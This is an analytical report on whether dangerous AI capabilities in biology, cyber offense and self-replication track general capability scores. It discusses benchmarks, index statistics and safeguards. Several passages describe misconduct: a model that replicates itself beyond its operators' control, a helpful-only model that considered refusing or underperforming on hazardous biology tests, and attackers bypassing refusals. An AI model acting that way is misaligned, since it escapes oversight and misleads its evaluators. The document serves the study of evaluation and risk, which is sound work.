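# Whether Dangerous AI Capabilities Track General Capability

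## What it means for a dangerous ability to track general capability

Large language models are AI systems that learn from very large amounts of text and can then answer questions, write software and carry out long tasks on a computer. Some of their abilities could contribute materially to large-scale harm, and these are called dangerous capabilities. This report covers three: knowledge useful for biological weapons, skill at attacking computer systems, and the ability of a model to copy and sustain itself without human help.

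Developers and outside researchers often combine a model's results on many varied tests into a general capability score. If dangerous abilities follow that score closely, it can serve as a warning sign for all of them with little extra testing. If they don't, each ability needs its own measurement, and a modest general score doesn't rule any of them out. Measuring each ability separately takes a lot of work. For biology and chemistry alone, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 describes automated tests, specialists probing the model for weaknesses, one trial with five three-person teams, another with ten chemists, and a 16-hour exercise in which six biologists worked with language-model experts.

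### Danger and the three domains

An impressive skill is not necessarily dangerous. In *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, a 2026 guide from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), Carter Musheno counts a capability as dangerous when it materially weakens a constraint on a credible path to harm. By this definition, whether a capability is dangerous depends on who uses it. A state with laboratories and trained staff already has much of what it needs, while a novice has almost none of it, so the same model can change the prospects of one and not the other.

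In biology, the threat is that a model could give people the expertise they lack to make and spread a dangerous pathogen. In cyber offense, a model could find flaws in software and turn them into working attacks at a speed or scale that human attackers could not manage. In autonomous replication, which some researchers call self-proliferation, a model could obtain computing power, install working copies of itself and keep them running beyond its operators' control. This last threat does not require a human wrongdoer.

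Each domain includes abilities that differ widely in difficulty. Anthropic's risk policy distinguishes a model that could significantly help people with basic technical training produce a known chemical or biological weapon from one that could replace the scarce experts needed to develop a new one. The company treats Mythos 5 as having the easier ability and judges that it lacks the harder one, though with much less confidence than for earlier models. For cyber offense, the policy similarly distinguishes technical help with attacks that humans direct from attacks that a model conducts alone. A general capability score might predict the easier ability in a domain well but the harder one badly.

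### Where abilities come from and how researchers score them

In pretraining, a developer adjusts a model's parameters, also called weights, until it predicts the next piece of text well across an enormous collection of writing. The model learns about virology and network security along with the other subjects in the collection. Post-training is any training that follows, such as practice on worked examples, rewards for correct solutions, and training to decline harmful requests. Fine-tuning is further training on a smaller, chosen set of material. The developer may do it as part of post-training, and anyone who downloads an open-weight model, whose parameters the developer has published, can do it too.

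The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) observes that improvements increasingly come from post-training. This gives some reason to expect abilities to improve at different rates, because pretraining covers a broad range of material while post-training improves the abilities the developer chooses. Musheno attributes the early rise of cyber capability partly to this selectivity, since training favors skills that are easy to check, such as coding.

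A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a rule for scoring them. MMLU, for example, is a multiple-choice exam across dozens of academic and professional subjects. A general capability score combines many benchmarks. The research group Epoch AI produces one such score, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), by fitting one number to results on tests of differing difficulty. Any such score obscures much of the variation in a system's abilities. Bengio and colleagues call current abilities "jagged" because systems that answer expert-level science questions can still fail to count the objects in a picture.

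### Three claims that sound alike

A dangerous capability tracks general capability if the general score predicts it with small error. The simplest prediction is a straight line,

h = a + b·g + e,

where g is a model's general score, h its score in the hazardous domain, a and b are constants fitted across many models, and e is the residual, the gap between the actual domain score and the predicted one. Tracking means small residuals, which is a stricter demand than a high correlation. If the correlation is r, the typical residual equals √(1 − r²) times the spread of the domain scores. A correlation of 0.9 therefore still leaves 44% of the spread. Where domain scores have a standard deviation of 15 points, the line will typically miss by six or seven.

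People who say that hazards track general capability may mean any of these:

- **Correlation:** models with higher general scores also have higher hazard scores.
- **Common growth:** both scores rise from one year's models to the next.
- **Inseparability:** nobody can change the dangerous ability without also changing general performance.

Correlation and common growth describe the models developers have built, while inseparability is a claim about what would happen if someone built a model differently. A scatterplot of existing models therefore can't show whether a dangerous ability is inseparable from general capability.

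| Invented model | General score | Hazard score | Predicted hazard score | Residual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, 2022 | 30 | 20 | 20 | 0 |
| B, 2023 | 45 | 35 | 35 | 0 |
| C, 2024 | 60 | 50 | 50 | 0 |
| D, 2025 | 75 | 65 | 65 | 0 |
| D, rebuilt without hazardous material | 74 | 25 | 64 | −39 |
| B, fine-tuned on hazardous material | 45 | 60 | 35 | +25 |

In models A to D, the hazard score and the general score are perfectly correlated and rise steadily together. Their developers all trained on ever more of the same kind of text, including hazardous passages, which raised both scores. When D was rebuilt without the hazardous material, its hazard score collapsed and its general score barely moved, so the correlation came from the training data. Separability is the degree to which an intervention can change one score without much changing the other. The altered version of B shows that the scores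 can also separate in the dangerous direction. An observer who watched only general scores would have seen a mediocre model from 2023 and missed the hazard.

A dangerous ability and general capability can also grow together while the correlation between them is of little use. Suppose all the 2025 models had general scores between 70 and 80 but hazard scores anywhere from 40 to 70. Pooling them with weaker models from earlier years could still produce a strong correlation, because the older models score low on both scales. Yet the general score would hardly help anyone decide which of the 2025 models to examine first.

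So which claim matters depends on the decision. A regulator screening new models needs small residuals among models of the same generation. A forecaster estimating roughly when a given level of hazard will arrive needs only common growth. A developer who hopes to sell a capable model without bioweapons knowledge needs inseparability to be false.

### Knowledge and skill

Most hazard scores that are easy to obtain measure knowledge rather than skill. Knowledge here means the ability to pick out or state a correct fact. Skill means the ability to complete a task, which includes putting the steps in order, noticing when one has failed, and recovering.

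The standard public test of hazardous knowledge is the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP) benchmark. According to the Center for AI Safety's *The WMDP Benchmark*, a research nonprofit and the data company Scale AI convened the consortium of more than twenty universities, consultancies and companies that produced it. Li, Pan and colleagues (2024) report in *The WMDP Benchmark* that it cost more than $200,000 to write. It has 4,157 questions: 1,520 in biology, 2,225 in cybersecurity and 412 in chemistry. Each has four possible answers, so a model that guesses will get about 25%.

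The questions are based on threat models. The biology questions follow a chain from planning an attack through designing, building and testing an agent. The cybersecurity questions follow an attack from scouting the target to keeping control of it afterwards, and about two thirds of them cover finding flaws and preparing ways to exploit them, which is often the hardest stage. At least two experts from different organizations checked every question.

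Publishing a test of dangerous facts would spread them, so the questions cover precursors to the hazardous knowledge, components of it, and closely related topics. Reviewers removed any questions they considered sensitive, including 122 biology questions that Li and colleagues kept as a private check. Two models scored about the same on the private questions as on the public ones, both before and after a procedure meant to erase hazardous knowledge. This is decent evidence that the public questions can stand in for more sensitive ones of the same format, but it doesn't show whether a model could guide someone through the work.

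Li and colleagues argue that a low score on WMDP suggests a model lacks knowledge it would need, but a high score does not show that the model is dangerous, since it may be unable to combine the facts into a workable sequence. Models may also have memorized the material, especially in biology, where many questions draw on open-access papers that were probably in the training data. GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, already answered 82% of the biology questions correctly, which leaves little room to tell today's models apart. Researchers still use WMDP mainly to check whether they have removed knowledge from small models, as in *Disentangling Forgetting from Utility* (2026).

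Other factors also affect whether a capable model leads to actual harm. Musheno cites a study in which non-experts with a leading model had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible protocol for recovering a virus, compared with people who had only the internet. In a separate trial, 153 participants worked in a real laboratory, and AI help made no significant difference to whether they completed a multi-stage task. The trials differed in more than the setting, and the second result doesn't show that AI help had no effect. Still, an improvement in written protocols need not carry over to laboratory work. Critics of knowledge tests go further and say that materials and equipment are the real bottleneck. Li and colleagues reply that automation and outsourced laboratory work may ease that bottleneck, and that some knowledge helps people get around it.

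Musheno remarked that models do not become more dangerous evenly across domains as they grow more intelligent. He may well be right about danger, because making a pathogen requires physical materials and a software attack doesn't. But danger could grow unevenly even if a model's underlying abilities in both domains followed its general score exactly.

### Ability and refusal

On WMDP, the evaluator records the letter (A, B, C or D) to which the model gives the highest probability as its answer, so the model cannot decline to answer. Most tests of skill allow refusals, which lower the score without removing the ability.

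The clearest case is from June 2026, when Anthropic released one model under two names. Claude Fable 5 is for the general public and has extra safeguards in biology and cybersecurity. Claude Mythos 5, which is for a small number of vetted partners, has the same weights with some of those safeguards lifted. On SWE-bench Pro, a benchmark of real software engineering problems, Anthropic reports 80.3% for Mythos 5 and 80% for Fable 5.

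Cyber offense looks quite different. ExploitBench gives a model 41 known flaws in Chrome's JavaScript engine and counts how many of 16 milestones toward a working attack it reaches. With safeguards off, Mythos 5 averaged 10.75 milestones, against 5.56 for an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. Fable 5's safeguards flagged 407 of 410 attempts. On most interfaces, flagged requests go to Opus 4.8, so Anthropic describes Fable 5's cyber performance as nearly identical to Opus 4.8's.

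Fable 5's public behavior would therefore give it a leading general score and a large negative residual in cyber offense. It would look just like the rebuilt model D in the table, but the resemblance would be misleading because Fable 5's weights still contain the ability. The safeguards can also slightly change general scores. On Terminal-Bench 2.1, a set of command-line tasks, about a fifth of Fable 5's attempts fell back to the older model, and it scored 84.3%, compared with 88% for Mythos 5.

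A model's safeguards can change without any change to its weights. *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) reports that in August 2026 Anthropic cut Fable 5's biology blocks by about 85% to reduce false alarms, but kept blocking dual-use work such as virology. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, from November 2026, again describes Fable and Mythos as sharing one underlying model.

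Across companies, how often models help with harmful requests seems to have little to do with their ability. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025) compared models with similarly high scores on hazardous biology and found that some Claude models refused 90 to 95% of harmful requests, while several of Alibaba's Qwen models refused less than 40%. *PropensityBench* (2025), which tests whether models choose harmful means when they have the chance, found that this tendency was largely unrelated to general capability.

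*FUSE* (Jin, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) scored twelve commercial models in chemistry and biology on their knowledge, their resistance to a persistent attacker, and the usability of their answers once an attack succeeds. The correlations among these scores ranged from 0.33 to 0.56, but with only twelve models, they are compatible with anything from no relation to a strong one. The pattern over 41 months of releases is more informative. Knowledge rose within every model family, while resistance to attackers improved in only some.

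Jin and colleagues include all of this in their definition of dangerous capability. That is sensible for judging what a stranger could extract from a public product, but it makes it harder to tell whether dangerous abilities track general capability. A hazard score could diverge from general capability merely because one company trains its models to refuse more strictly than another. The underlying ability also matters because attackers can use prompts to bypass a model's refusals or steal its weights. Anthropic itself thinks that a determined and well-resourced state could have a significant chance of reaching Mythos 5's unprotected biological capabilities.

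Developers therefore run many of their hazard tests on a "helpful-only" version of the model, without the training to refuse. Even then, the results may not fully reflect the model's ability. Anthropic found that the helpful-only version of Mythos 5 considered refusing or underperforming on a small fraction of hazardous biology tasks, though the company doubts that this changed its conclusions.

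## How closely hazard scores follow general scores across models

Researchers can't observe general capability directly, so they infer it from the fact that models that do well on one benchmark tend to do well on others. In 1904, Charles Spearman noticed the same pattern in people and proposed that a single quantity, general intelligence, lay behind it. Two common methods use this pattern to give each AI model a general capability score. Principal component analysis needs a result for every model on every test, while the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) works even when most of those results are missing.

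### The first principal component

The table has a row for each model and a column for each benchmark. Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024), in *Safetywashing*, begin by standardizing each column so that its average is 0 and its standard deviation is 1, which puts easy and hard tests on the same scale. They then give each benchmark a weight, and a model's capability score is the weighted sum of its standardized results:

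capability score = w₁z₁ + w₂z₂ + … + w₁₂z₁₂

Here z₁ to z₁₂ are the model's results on twelve benchmarks, and the squares of the weights add up to 1. Of the sets of weights that meet this condition, the first principal component is the one that spreads the models' scores as far apart as possible.

If all the tests correlate positively, their weights are similar and the score is close to a plain average. In *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, Krakauer (2026) found weights between 0.44 and 0.46 for five well-known benchmarks. With twelve equal weights of 0.29, a model that beat the average by one standard deviation on every test would score about 3.5. In Ren and colleagues' table, Llama-3 70B Instruct scores 4.58 and the much smaller Qwen-1.5 0.5B-Chat scores −7.56.

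Ren and colleagues found that the first component accounted for 70.8% of the variance in benchmark scores among 26 chat models and 78.3% among 27 base models, which have only been pretrained. A single number therefore leaves out about 29% of the variance for chat models and 22% for base models. If twelve benchmarks had nothing in common, the first component would account for little more than a twelfth.

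### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Full tables are hard to come by, because new models rarely take old tests and old models rarely take new ones. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, had 1,324 results for 179 models and 38 benchmarks, enough to fill about a fifth of the table. They dealt with the gaps by estimating the difficulty of the tests at the same time as the capability of the models, much as examiners do when students sit different papers. The formula is

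predicted score = 1 / (1 + exp(−a(C − D)))

where C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty and a is the benchmark's slope. When C equals D, the predicted score is 50%. The slope determines how quickly the score changes as capability moves away from that point. Epoch AI's *Methodology* illustrates this with two benchmarks that have the same difficulty, 145.4:

| Model's ECI | Expected score on WeirdML (slope 0.08) | Expected score on ARC-AGI (slope 0.21) |
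|---|---|---|
| 140 | 39% | 25% |
| 145 | 49% | 48% |
| 150 | 59% | 72% |

A ten-point increase in capability corresponds to a gain of 20 percentage points on WeirdML and 47 on ARC-AGI. Because its scores rise more steeply, ARC-AGI better separates models close to its difficulty level, but any two models far above that level would both score near 100%.

A computer searches for the values of C, D and a that best reproduce the actual scores. Many sets of values fit equally well. Adding ten to every C and D leaves the predicted scores unchanged, because they depend only on the difference between C and D. Doubling every C and D while halving every a also leaves them unchanged. Epoch AI therefore sets the scale by fixing Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. The fit uses no information about release dates, developers or computing power.

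The resulting scale is good for ranking models and predicting their scores, but its units are less meaningful. Lewis (2026), in an essay on why general capability has no good y-axis, compares the index to IQ. An increase from 115 to 130 isn't necessarily the same gain in ability as one from 85 to 100, because the statistical model's assumptions set the spacing.

Ho and colleagues predicted benchmark scores from a single general score for each model. On average, their predictions accounted for 81% of the variance in scores on benchmarks with more than 40 results, and 71% on those with more than 25. The errors differed between Anthropic's and Google's models. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did better than predicted on SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark, and Gemini 2.0 Flash did worse. On GeoBench, which uses images, several Claude models did worse than predicted and Gemini models did better. Ho and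 colleagues interpret this as weak evidence that the two developers train for different things.

### Hazardous knowledge in 2024

Ren and colleagues suspected that many benchmarks presented as measures of safety mostly measured general capability, so a developer could train a bigger model and call the result progress on safety. They built their capability score to test this, and calculated its correlation with each safety benchmark across their chat models. They used Spearman's rank correlation, which compares the order of the models on two scales and ignores the size of the gaps between their scores.

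WMDP, the multiple-choice test of hazardous knowledge, was one of the benchmarks:

| WMDP subject | Correlation with capability score | Correlation with training compute |
|---|---|---|
| Biology | −0.875 | −0.911 |
| Chemistry | −0.811 | −0.830 |
| Cybersecurity | −0.860 | −0.857 |

The WMDP correlations are negative because Ren and colleagues scored every benchmark so that higher meant safer. A model with more hazardous knowledge therefore got a lower WMDP score. With the scale reversed, the correlations are positive, meaning that more capable models tended to answer more of the hazardous questions correctly.

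In 2024, WMDP, a test of hazardous knowledge, tracked general capability about as closely as an ordinary capability benchmark did. Its correlation with the composite capability score was 0.81 to 0.875. For comparison, Ren and colleagues mention that scores on the math sections of the SAT and ACT, two American college entrance exams, correlate at 0.815. Their ordinary capability benchmarks correlated with one another at 0.675 on average, but a single test usually correlates better with a composite, in which much of the noise averages out, than with another single test. It is fairer to compare WMDP with the benchmarks' own correlations with the composite. The first component captured 70.8% of the variance, which implies that a typical benchmark correlated with the composite at about 0.84 (the square root of 0.708). WMDP was in that range even though it was not part of the composite.

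This is good evidence about knowledge in a very mixed group of models, but not much evidence about models of similar strength. Ren and colleagues went further and wrote that the potential for weaponization increases significantly as models become more capable. Multiple-choice answers can't establish that claim, though it may be true.

*The Bitter Lesson for AI Safety Research* (adamk, Ren and colleagues, 2024) summarized the paper on the forum LessWrong. A reader objected that correlations between hazard scores and general scores describe how AI has developed so far, not the benchmark itself. The reader argued that the WMDP correlation would change sign if developers started erasing hazardous knowledge from their best models. adamk agreed that the correlations don't show an intrinsic or causal connection and may not persist in models built with new safety techniques. He thought the method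 made most sense among models built in the same way, or even within one family.

### Newer evidence on the general factor

Later work has mostly confirmed that one dimension dominates ordinary benchmarks. Epoch AI compared rank correlations among benchmarks in mathematics, coding, reasoning and a mixed remainder. The median was 0.79 for two benchmarks in the same category and 0.68 for two in different categories, so models' ranks in coding predict their ranks in mathematics nearly as well as another mathematics test would. The median correlation between a benchmark and the ECI was 0.90, though this is inflated because the index uses those same benchmarks as inputs. Correlations with the index ranged from 0.46 to 0.96 across benchmarks.

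A new hazard benchmark could fall anywhere in that range. The ECI uses almost no cybersecurity tests, so its median of 0.90 can't replace a measurement in that domain.

Factor analysis, a relative of principal component analysis, separates what tests have in common from what is specific to each. Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh (2026), in *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities*, applied it to 156 models and ten benchmarks and found a single factor that accounted for 75% of the variance. But among the models that took their visual puzzle test, which involves completing a pattern of shapes, scores had a correlation of only 0.09 with the average of eleven standard benchmarks. That figure is very uncertain because it comes from at most ten models, but it illustrates that the general factor summarizes only the tests people have chosen to run.

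Zhu (2026), in *One Capability or Many?*, ran a more demanding test on a July 2026 leaderboard snapshot. Zhu took 96 model versions with scores on all twelve benchmarks, hid one benchmark at a time, and predicted it from the other eleven. For four benchmarks of paid professional or agentic work, the average of the other scores predicted 77% of the variance. Describing each model with three numbers instead of one raised this to 81%. The improvement was small but probably real, although it reversed under another prediction method that fitted the data less well.

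Zhu's procedure comes close to the definition of tracking because it measures the error in predicting unseen scores. An accuracy of 77% is impressive, but the spread of the prediction errors is still about 48% of the spread of the scores. Hazard benchmarks may not be as predictable, and few of them have results for enough models to find out. Jin and colleagues point out that tests of dangerous capabilities tend to cover one company's models or one capability, and that their results don't combine into a common profile.

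The General-Purpose AI Policy Lab's *A four axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index* (2026) scores each model on four abilities instead of one. The fit placed the WMDP biology and chemistry tests, which measure hazardous knowledge, on the same axis as graduate-level science questions and FrontierMath's very hard mathematics problems. Long software and freelance tasks defined a different axis. If this is right, a score for scientific knowledge should predict hazardous biology knowledge better than a broad average does, and neither would reliably predict whether a model can complete a long project.

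The arrangement depends on assumptions about human experts and successive model releases. Only 6% of the pairings of test-taker and benchmark had scores, and without those assumptions, repeated runs gave different axes. The comparison with people also shows that these scores are weak evidence of practical skill. The best model answered 87.5% of the WMDP biology questions correctly, against 60.5% for human experts, and 80.9% of the chemistry questions, against 43.3% for experts. The lab's researchers attribute this to the breadth of the models' recall.

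### What makes up a domain score

Splitting the residual into its sources makes it easier to see what could cause a model to stray from the line:

h = a + b·g + t + l + n

As before, h is the hazard score and g is the general score. The residual is the sum of the last three terms, which are domain-specific training (t), elicitation (l) and noise (n). Each is measured relative to what is usual for a model with that general score.

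Domain-specific training covers everything the developer did to teach this subject more or less than others. The *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026) may contain an example. It compares a model built for programming, CWM, with three similarly capable open models:

| Model | WMDP biology | WMDP chemistry |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 Maverick | 86.4% | 76.5% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 86.3% | 73.3% |
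| Qwen3-Coder | 83.2% | 65.9% |
| CWM | 78.1% | 64.6% |

The two programming models come last in both subjects, as one would expect if their developers had favored code over science, although four models are too few to prove it.

Elicitation is how much of a model's ability the test brings out. It depends on the prompt, the tools available, the number of attempts and whether the model refuses. Noise includes luck in which questions the test includes. The version of WMDP's chemistry section that researchers now use has 408 questions, so a model that knew the answers to 75% of all such questions would usually score between 71% and 79%.

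If the developers with the most money buy more biology data along with more of everything else, domain-specific training rises with general capability. We can then write its full contribution as c·g + t, where t is now only the part that doesn't rise with g. A line fitted to these models will have a slope of b + c. However much data we collect on them, we can't tell how much of that slope is b and how much is c, the part that a developer could have skipped.

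Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* describes the same ambiguity using two possible worlds. In the "deep" world, a single underlying ability governs performance on all sorts of tasks, so raising it improves performance on all of them. In the "contingent" world, the abilities are unrelated, but models improve at all of them because customers want them all and developers work on each one. Benchmark results would look much the same in either world.

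The first component in the analysis reflected general capability and accounted for about half the variance. The second was associated with higher scores on agentic tasks and lower scores on vision and advanced mathematics, and the five models that scored highest on it were all versions of Claude. Anthropic had concentrated on agentic coding, and its models didn't become exceptional at advanced mathematics as a side effect. The essay treats this as weak evidence for the contingent world, which seems about right because the second component was only borderline significant. If the contingent world is closer to the truth, dangerous abilities should be easier to leave out of a model.

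### Why the range of models matters

When the correlation is 0.9, the residual spread is 44% of the spread in hazard scores across all the models used to calculate it. Among models with similar general capability, the residuals stay the same size, but general capability explains less of the spread.

Take the earlier example, in which hazard scores had a standard deviation of 15 points. At a correlation of 0.9, general capability contributes a spread of 13.5 points and the residual 6.5. (The two combine through their squares: 13.5² + 6.5² is about 15².) Now keep only models that span a third of the usual range of general scores:

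| | All models | Models spanning a third of the range |
|---|---|---|
| Spread due to general capability | 13.5 points | 4.5 points |
| Residual spread | 6.5 points | 6.5 points |
| Total spread | 15 points | 7.9 points |
| Correlation | 0.90 | 0.57 |
| Pairs of models that the general score ranks correctly | 86% | 69% |

The last row assumes that the scores follow a bell curve. Nothing about the models changes between the two columns, and the prediction for any one model is equally accurate in both. But in the second column, the residual makes up 82% of the spread. Someone who uses the general score to guess which of two models knows more hazardous biology will be wrong almost a third of the time, compared with half the time for a coin toss.

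The same arithmetic applies to *Safetywashing*, whose chat models ranged from half a billion to well over a hundred billion parameters. If we treat its rank correlations as ordinary ones and shrink the range to a third, they fall from 0.81–0.875 to about 0.42–0.52. This rough estimate assumes that residuals are the same size among the best models as among the rest, but it is closer than the full-range figures to what a regulator faces when choosing among this year's releases.

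### Four reasons to doubt the correlation

Including weak early models inflates the correlation between hazard scores and general scores. Epoch AI's collection, for example, includes a benchmark with results for models from GPT-2 XL, released in 2019, to Claude Opus 4.5, released in 2025. Almost any test would rank Claude Opus 4.5 above GPT-2 XL.

Zhu measured the effect of release date by removing the part of each benchmark's scores that it could predict and repeating the factor analysis. The leading factor's share of the benchmarks' shared variance fell from 74.5% to 59.6%. The 95% interval for this drop includes zero, but the drop grew to 24 percentage points when Zhu counted each base model only once. Model size has a similar effect. Kearns (2025), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, argues that the dominant factor in an older leaderboard is largely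 a proxy for size. Zhu reports that when Kearns removed the effect of size, the average correlation between tests fell from 0.64 to 0.48.

These adjustments test whether abilities correlate among models of the same date or size. A forecaster might not want to make them, because removing the effect of date also removes the real improvement in newer models.

For hazardous knowledge, comparing models within one family avoids much of the problem. *The Safety Gap Toolkit* (Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues, 2025) tested Llama-3 models with between 1 billion and 405 billion parameters on the WMDP biology questions. Accuracy rose steadily with size, from around 55% to about 85%, or 11 to 12 percentage points for each tenfold increase. The pattern was similar in WMDP's other subjects and in Alibaba's Qwen-2.5 family, which ranged from 0.5 billion to 72 billion parameters.

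These models share a developer and come from roughly the same period, so release dates can't be the main reason the larger ones know more. The finding makes it hard to dismiss the 2024 correlation as a result of when models were released. But it doesn't separate hazardous knowledge from general capability, because a larger model in the same family learns more about everything.

*Safetywashing* covered only 26 chat models. For the biology result, a standard approximation gives a 95% interval of about 0.74 to 0.94 for the true correlation. The residual spread would be 67% of the total spread at the low end of that interval and 34% at the high end, so we can't tell from this sample whether the general score predicts hazardous knowledge rather well or only moderately.

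Studies of recent models are often smaller still. Krakauer reports that the first component accounted for 92% of the variance on four benchmarks among eight models released from March 2023 to March 2024, but only 64% among four models released from September 2024 onward, when developers began training models to reason at length. If the drop held up, it would mean that models are becoming more specialized, but Krakauer says that four models are too few to confirm a second factor.

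When a test is saturated, meaning that most models get nearly everything right, its scores can no longer distinguish them. In the *Code World Model Preparedness Report*, the two best models on WMDP biology differ by a tenth of a percentage point, and each score has a margin of error of almost two points. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) lists a wider range of chemistry scores, from 58.6% to 78.2%, but the top three models are within 1.2 points of each other, well inside the noise for a test of 408 questions.

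Saturation lowers the correlation between hazard scores and general scores, because the remaining differences between models are mostly noise. It also shrinks the residuals in percentage points, because scores near the ceiling can't differ by much. A model that knew far more virology than its peers could score just two or three points above them on WMDP, so small residuals on a saturated test are poor evidence that hazardous capability tracks general capability.

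Statistical formulas treat each model as a separate piece of evidence, but many models are closely related. Xie, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Benchmarking via Representation Multi-task Learning*, analyzed 4,272 models on 56 subjects of the MMLU exam. The correlations between subjects ranged from 0.489 to 0.991, with a median of 0.916. However, about 98% of the models were community variants, most of them adapted from a small set of closely related originals. Adapted models mostly retain what the original learned from its training data, so these correlations are weaker evidence than the number of models suggests.

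Even models from rival companies aren't fully independent, because they learn from overlapping collections of internet text.

A wide spread of release dates inflates the correlation between hazard and general scores, while noise, saturation and a narrow range of models reduce it. Shared origins among the models mainly make the estimate look more certain than it is. Putting a single number on the relationship would be too strong, but it is fairly clear that hazardous *knowledge* rises with general capability when models differ greatly in strength, and that the general score is a much weaker guide to differences between models of the same generation.

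### What a domain-specific index can measure

Epoch AI also publishes versions of its index for single domains, but these can't show whether a dangerous ability is improving faster than other abilities over the long run.

Epoch AI's *Domain-specific ECI* keeps each benchmark's difficulty and slope from the general index and re-estimates each model's capability using only the benchmarks in one domain. It then rescales the results so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet is at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. A model with a mathematics ECI of 160 and a general ECI of 155 does as well in mathematics as one would expect from a model with a general ECI of 160. The five-point difference is a residual, in index units.

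In a simplified example, two benchmarks each have a difficulty of 140. Between a model at 130 and another at 150, scores rise from 20% to 80% on the fast benchmark and from 40% to 60% on the slow one. The general index gives each model only one capability value, so the difference between the benchmarks is attributed to their slopes, about 0.14 for the fast one and 0.04 for the slow one. When Epoch AI keeps those slopes and estimates capability from either benchmark alone, the models come out at 130 and 150. The capability estimates don't show the faster progress because the slopes already account for it. Fixing the same two models at the same two values in every domain would remove any trace of it that remained.

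Epoch AI acknowledges that, because of the rescaling, its domain indexes can't show whether ability in a domain has grown faster than general capability over several years. They can still show a sudden jump in one domain, or a family of models that goes from lagging to leading in it. Because the general index had so few cybersecurity tests, Epoch AI added 34 cyber benchmarks and refitted everything together before estimating the domain scores. The Cyber ECI is rescaled in the same way as the other domain indexes, so it has the same limit.

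Comparing rates of progress requires a unit from outside the index. One candidate is the time horizon, the length of task, in human working time, that a model can complete at a given success rate. Ho and colleagues found that their capability score accounted for 85% of the variance in the logarithm of models' time horizons. Because an hour of human work doesn't depend on a benchmark's slope, researchers who measure time horizons separately in two domains can compare how quickly each one doubles.

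## Biological weapons knowledge

Most of the evidence that hazardous biology knowledge rises with general capability comes from WMDP, which is the easiest of the main biology tests and the least like laboratory work. Newer tests resemble laboratory work more closely, and a few trials have measured what people can do with a model's help.

### From textbook questions to laboratory problems

Ho and Berg (2025), in *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk*, reviewed how eight AI companies test for biological risk. Automatically graded questions made up about 40% of Anthropic's tests, 50% of OpenAI's and 80% of Google DeepMind's. Ho and Berg thought many questions in WMDP, a common benchmark, resembled a science quiz, possibly because its designers wanted to help research on erasing knowledge from models more than to measure practical skill. LAB-Bench, another common benchmark,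 is closer to research, but one part of it asks models to find errors that the test writers put into published protocols, and anyone planning harm could look up the correct version.

The Virology Capabilities Test (VCT), from the biosecurity nonprofit SecureBio, mainly tests the ability to troubleshoot laboratory experiments. Many of its 322 questions include images. The questions are meant to have no answer on the internet and to depend on tacit knowledge, which practitioners pick up in the lab and seldom write down. A model gets credit only if it selects every correct answer, so guessing rarely works. SecureBio left out general molecular biology and overtly hazardous material.

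Expert virologists with internet access averaged 22.1% on Virology Capabilities Test (VCT) questions in their own specialties, while experts scored 60.5% on WMDP's biology section. Many of these virologists can presumably do the laboratory work that the VCT questions describe. A low VCT score therefore doesn't show that someone can't work with viruses, and we should be careful about what we infer from a high one.

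In early 2025, OpenAI's o3 model outscored 94% of the virologists, according to a post by METR (2026), a nonprofit that tests AI systems. In April 2026, SecureBio tested an unreleased version of GPT-5.5, which scored 52.0% and became the second model, after Gemini 3.1 Pro, to beat every expert who had taken the test. Once models outscore all the experts, a human baseline can't show how far ahead the next model is. SecureBio's *When AI outgrows our best scientists* describes this problem as pressing and neglected.

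The VCT still consists only of questions, whereas *ABC-Bench* (Liu, Nedungadi and colleagues, 2026) gives a model a computer with biology software. The model has three tasks: designing short pieces of DNA that join into a longer sequence, getting such pieces past the screening that DNA suppliers apply to orders, and programming a laboratory robot. A program grades the results and gives partial credit. For comparison, Liu and colleagues paid biologists to spend up to five hours on each task. These biologists had a PhD or similar experience and at least two years of programming in Python.

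| | DNA design | Order screening | Robot programming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 0.94 | 0.78 | 1.00 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.91 | refused | 0.73 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.96 | 0.39 | 0.51 |
| Qwen3.5 | 0.76 | 0.57 | 0.57 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 0.75 | 0.44 | 0.73 |
| Human experts (mean) | 0.33 | 0.22 | 0.20 |

Every model beat the median expert on the tasks it attempted, but the comparison overstates the models' advantage. The tasks are largely coding problems, and several biologists made coding errors. For DNA design, they would normally use a dedicated tool instead of writing a program.

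Scores on this test don't consistently follow general capability, even though the test depends heavily on coding. Claude Sonnet 4 beat Qwen3.5 by 20 points on DNA design but lost to it by 18 on order screening. Any ranking of the two models by general capability therefore gets at least one of these results wrong. Repeated runs gave standard errors of two points or less on these tasks, so random variation between runs doesn't explain the gaps. However, each task has at most ten variants, and a different set might have favored a different model.

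### The Bio Capabilities Index

SecureBio combines results from several such benchmarks into one number, the Bio Capabilities Index, using the same method as the ECI. Its public dashboard covers models from nine companies, released over more than three years. According to SecureBio's *Preparing for the “Bio Mythos” Moment*, scores have clearly risen across successive generations. But some newer models score below older ones in the same family because their developers have added safeguards that block risky biology tasks.

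An evaluator can count a refusal as a wrong answer or leave it out, and the choice can change how models rank. World Class Bio is a SecureBio test with 96 questions on very rare expert knowledge. GPT-5.4 refused about 16% of the questions and got 57.2% of the rest right. GPT-5.5 refused about 5% and scored 53.2%. Counting GPT-5.4's refusals as wrong answers would lower its score to about 48%, putting it behind GPT-5.5.

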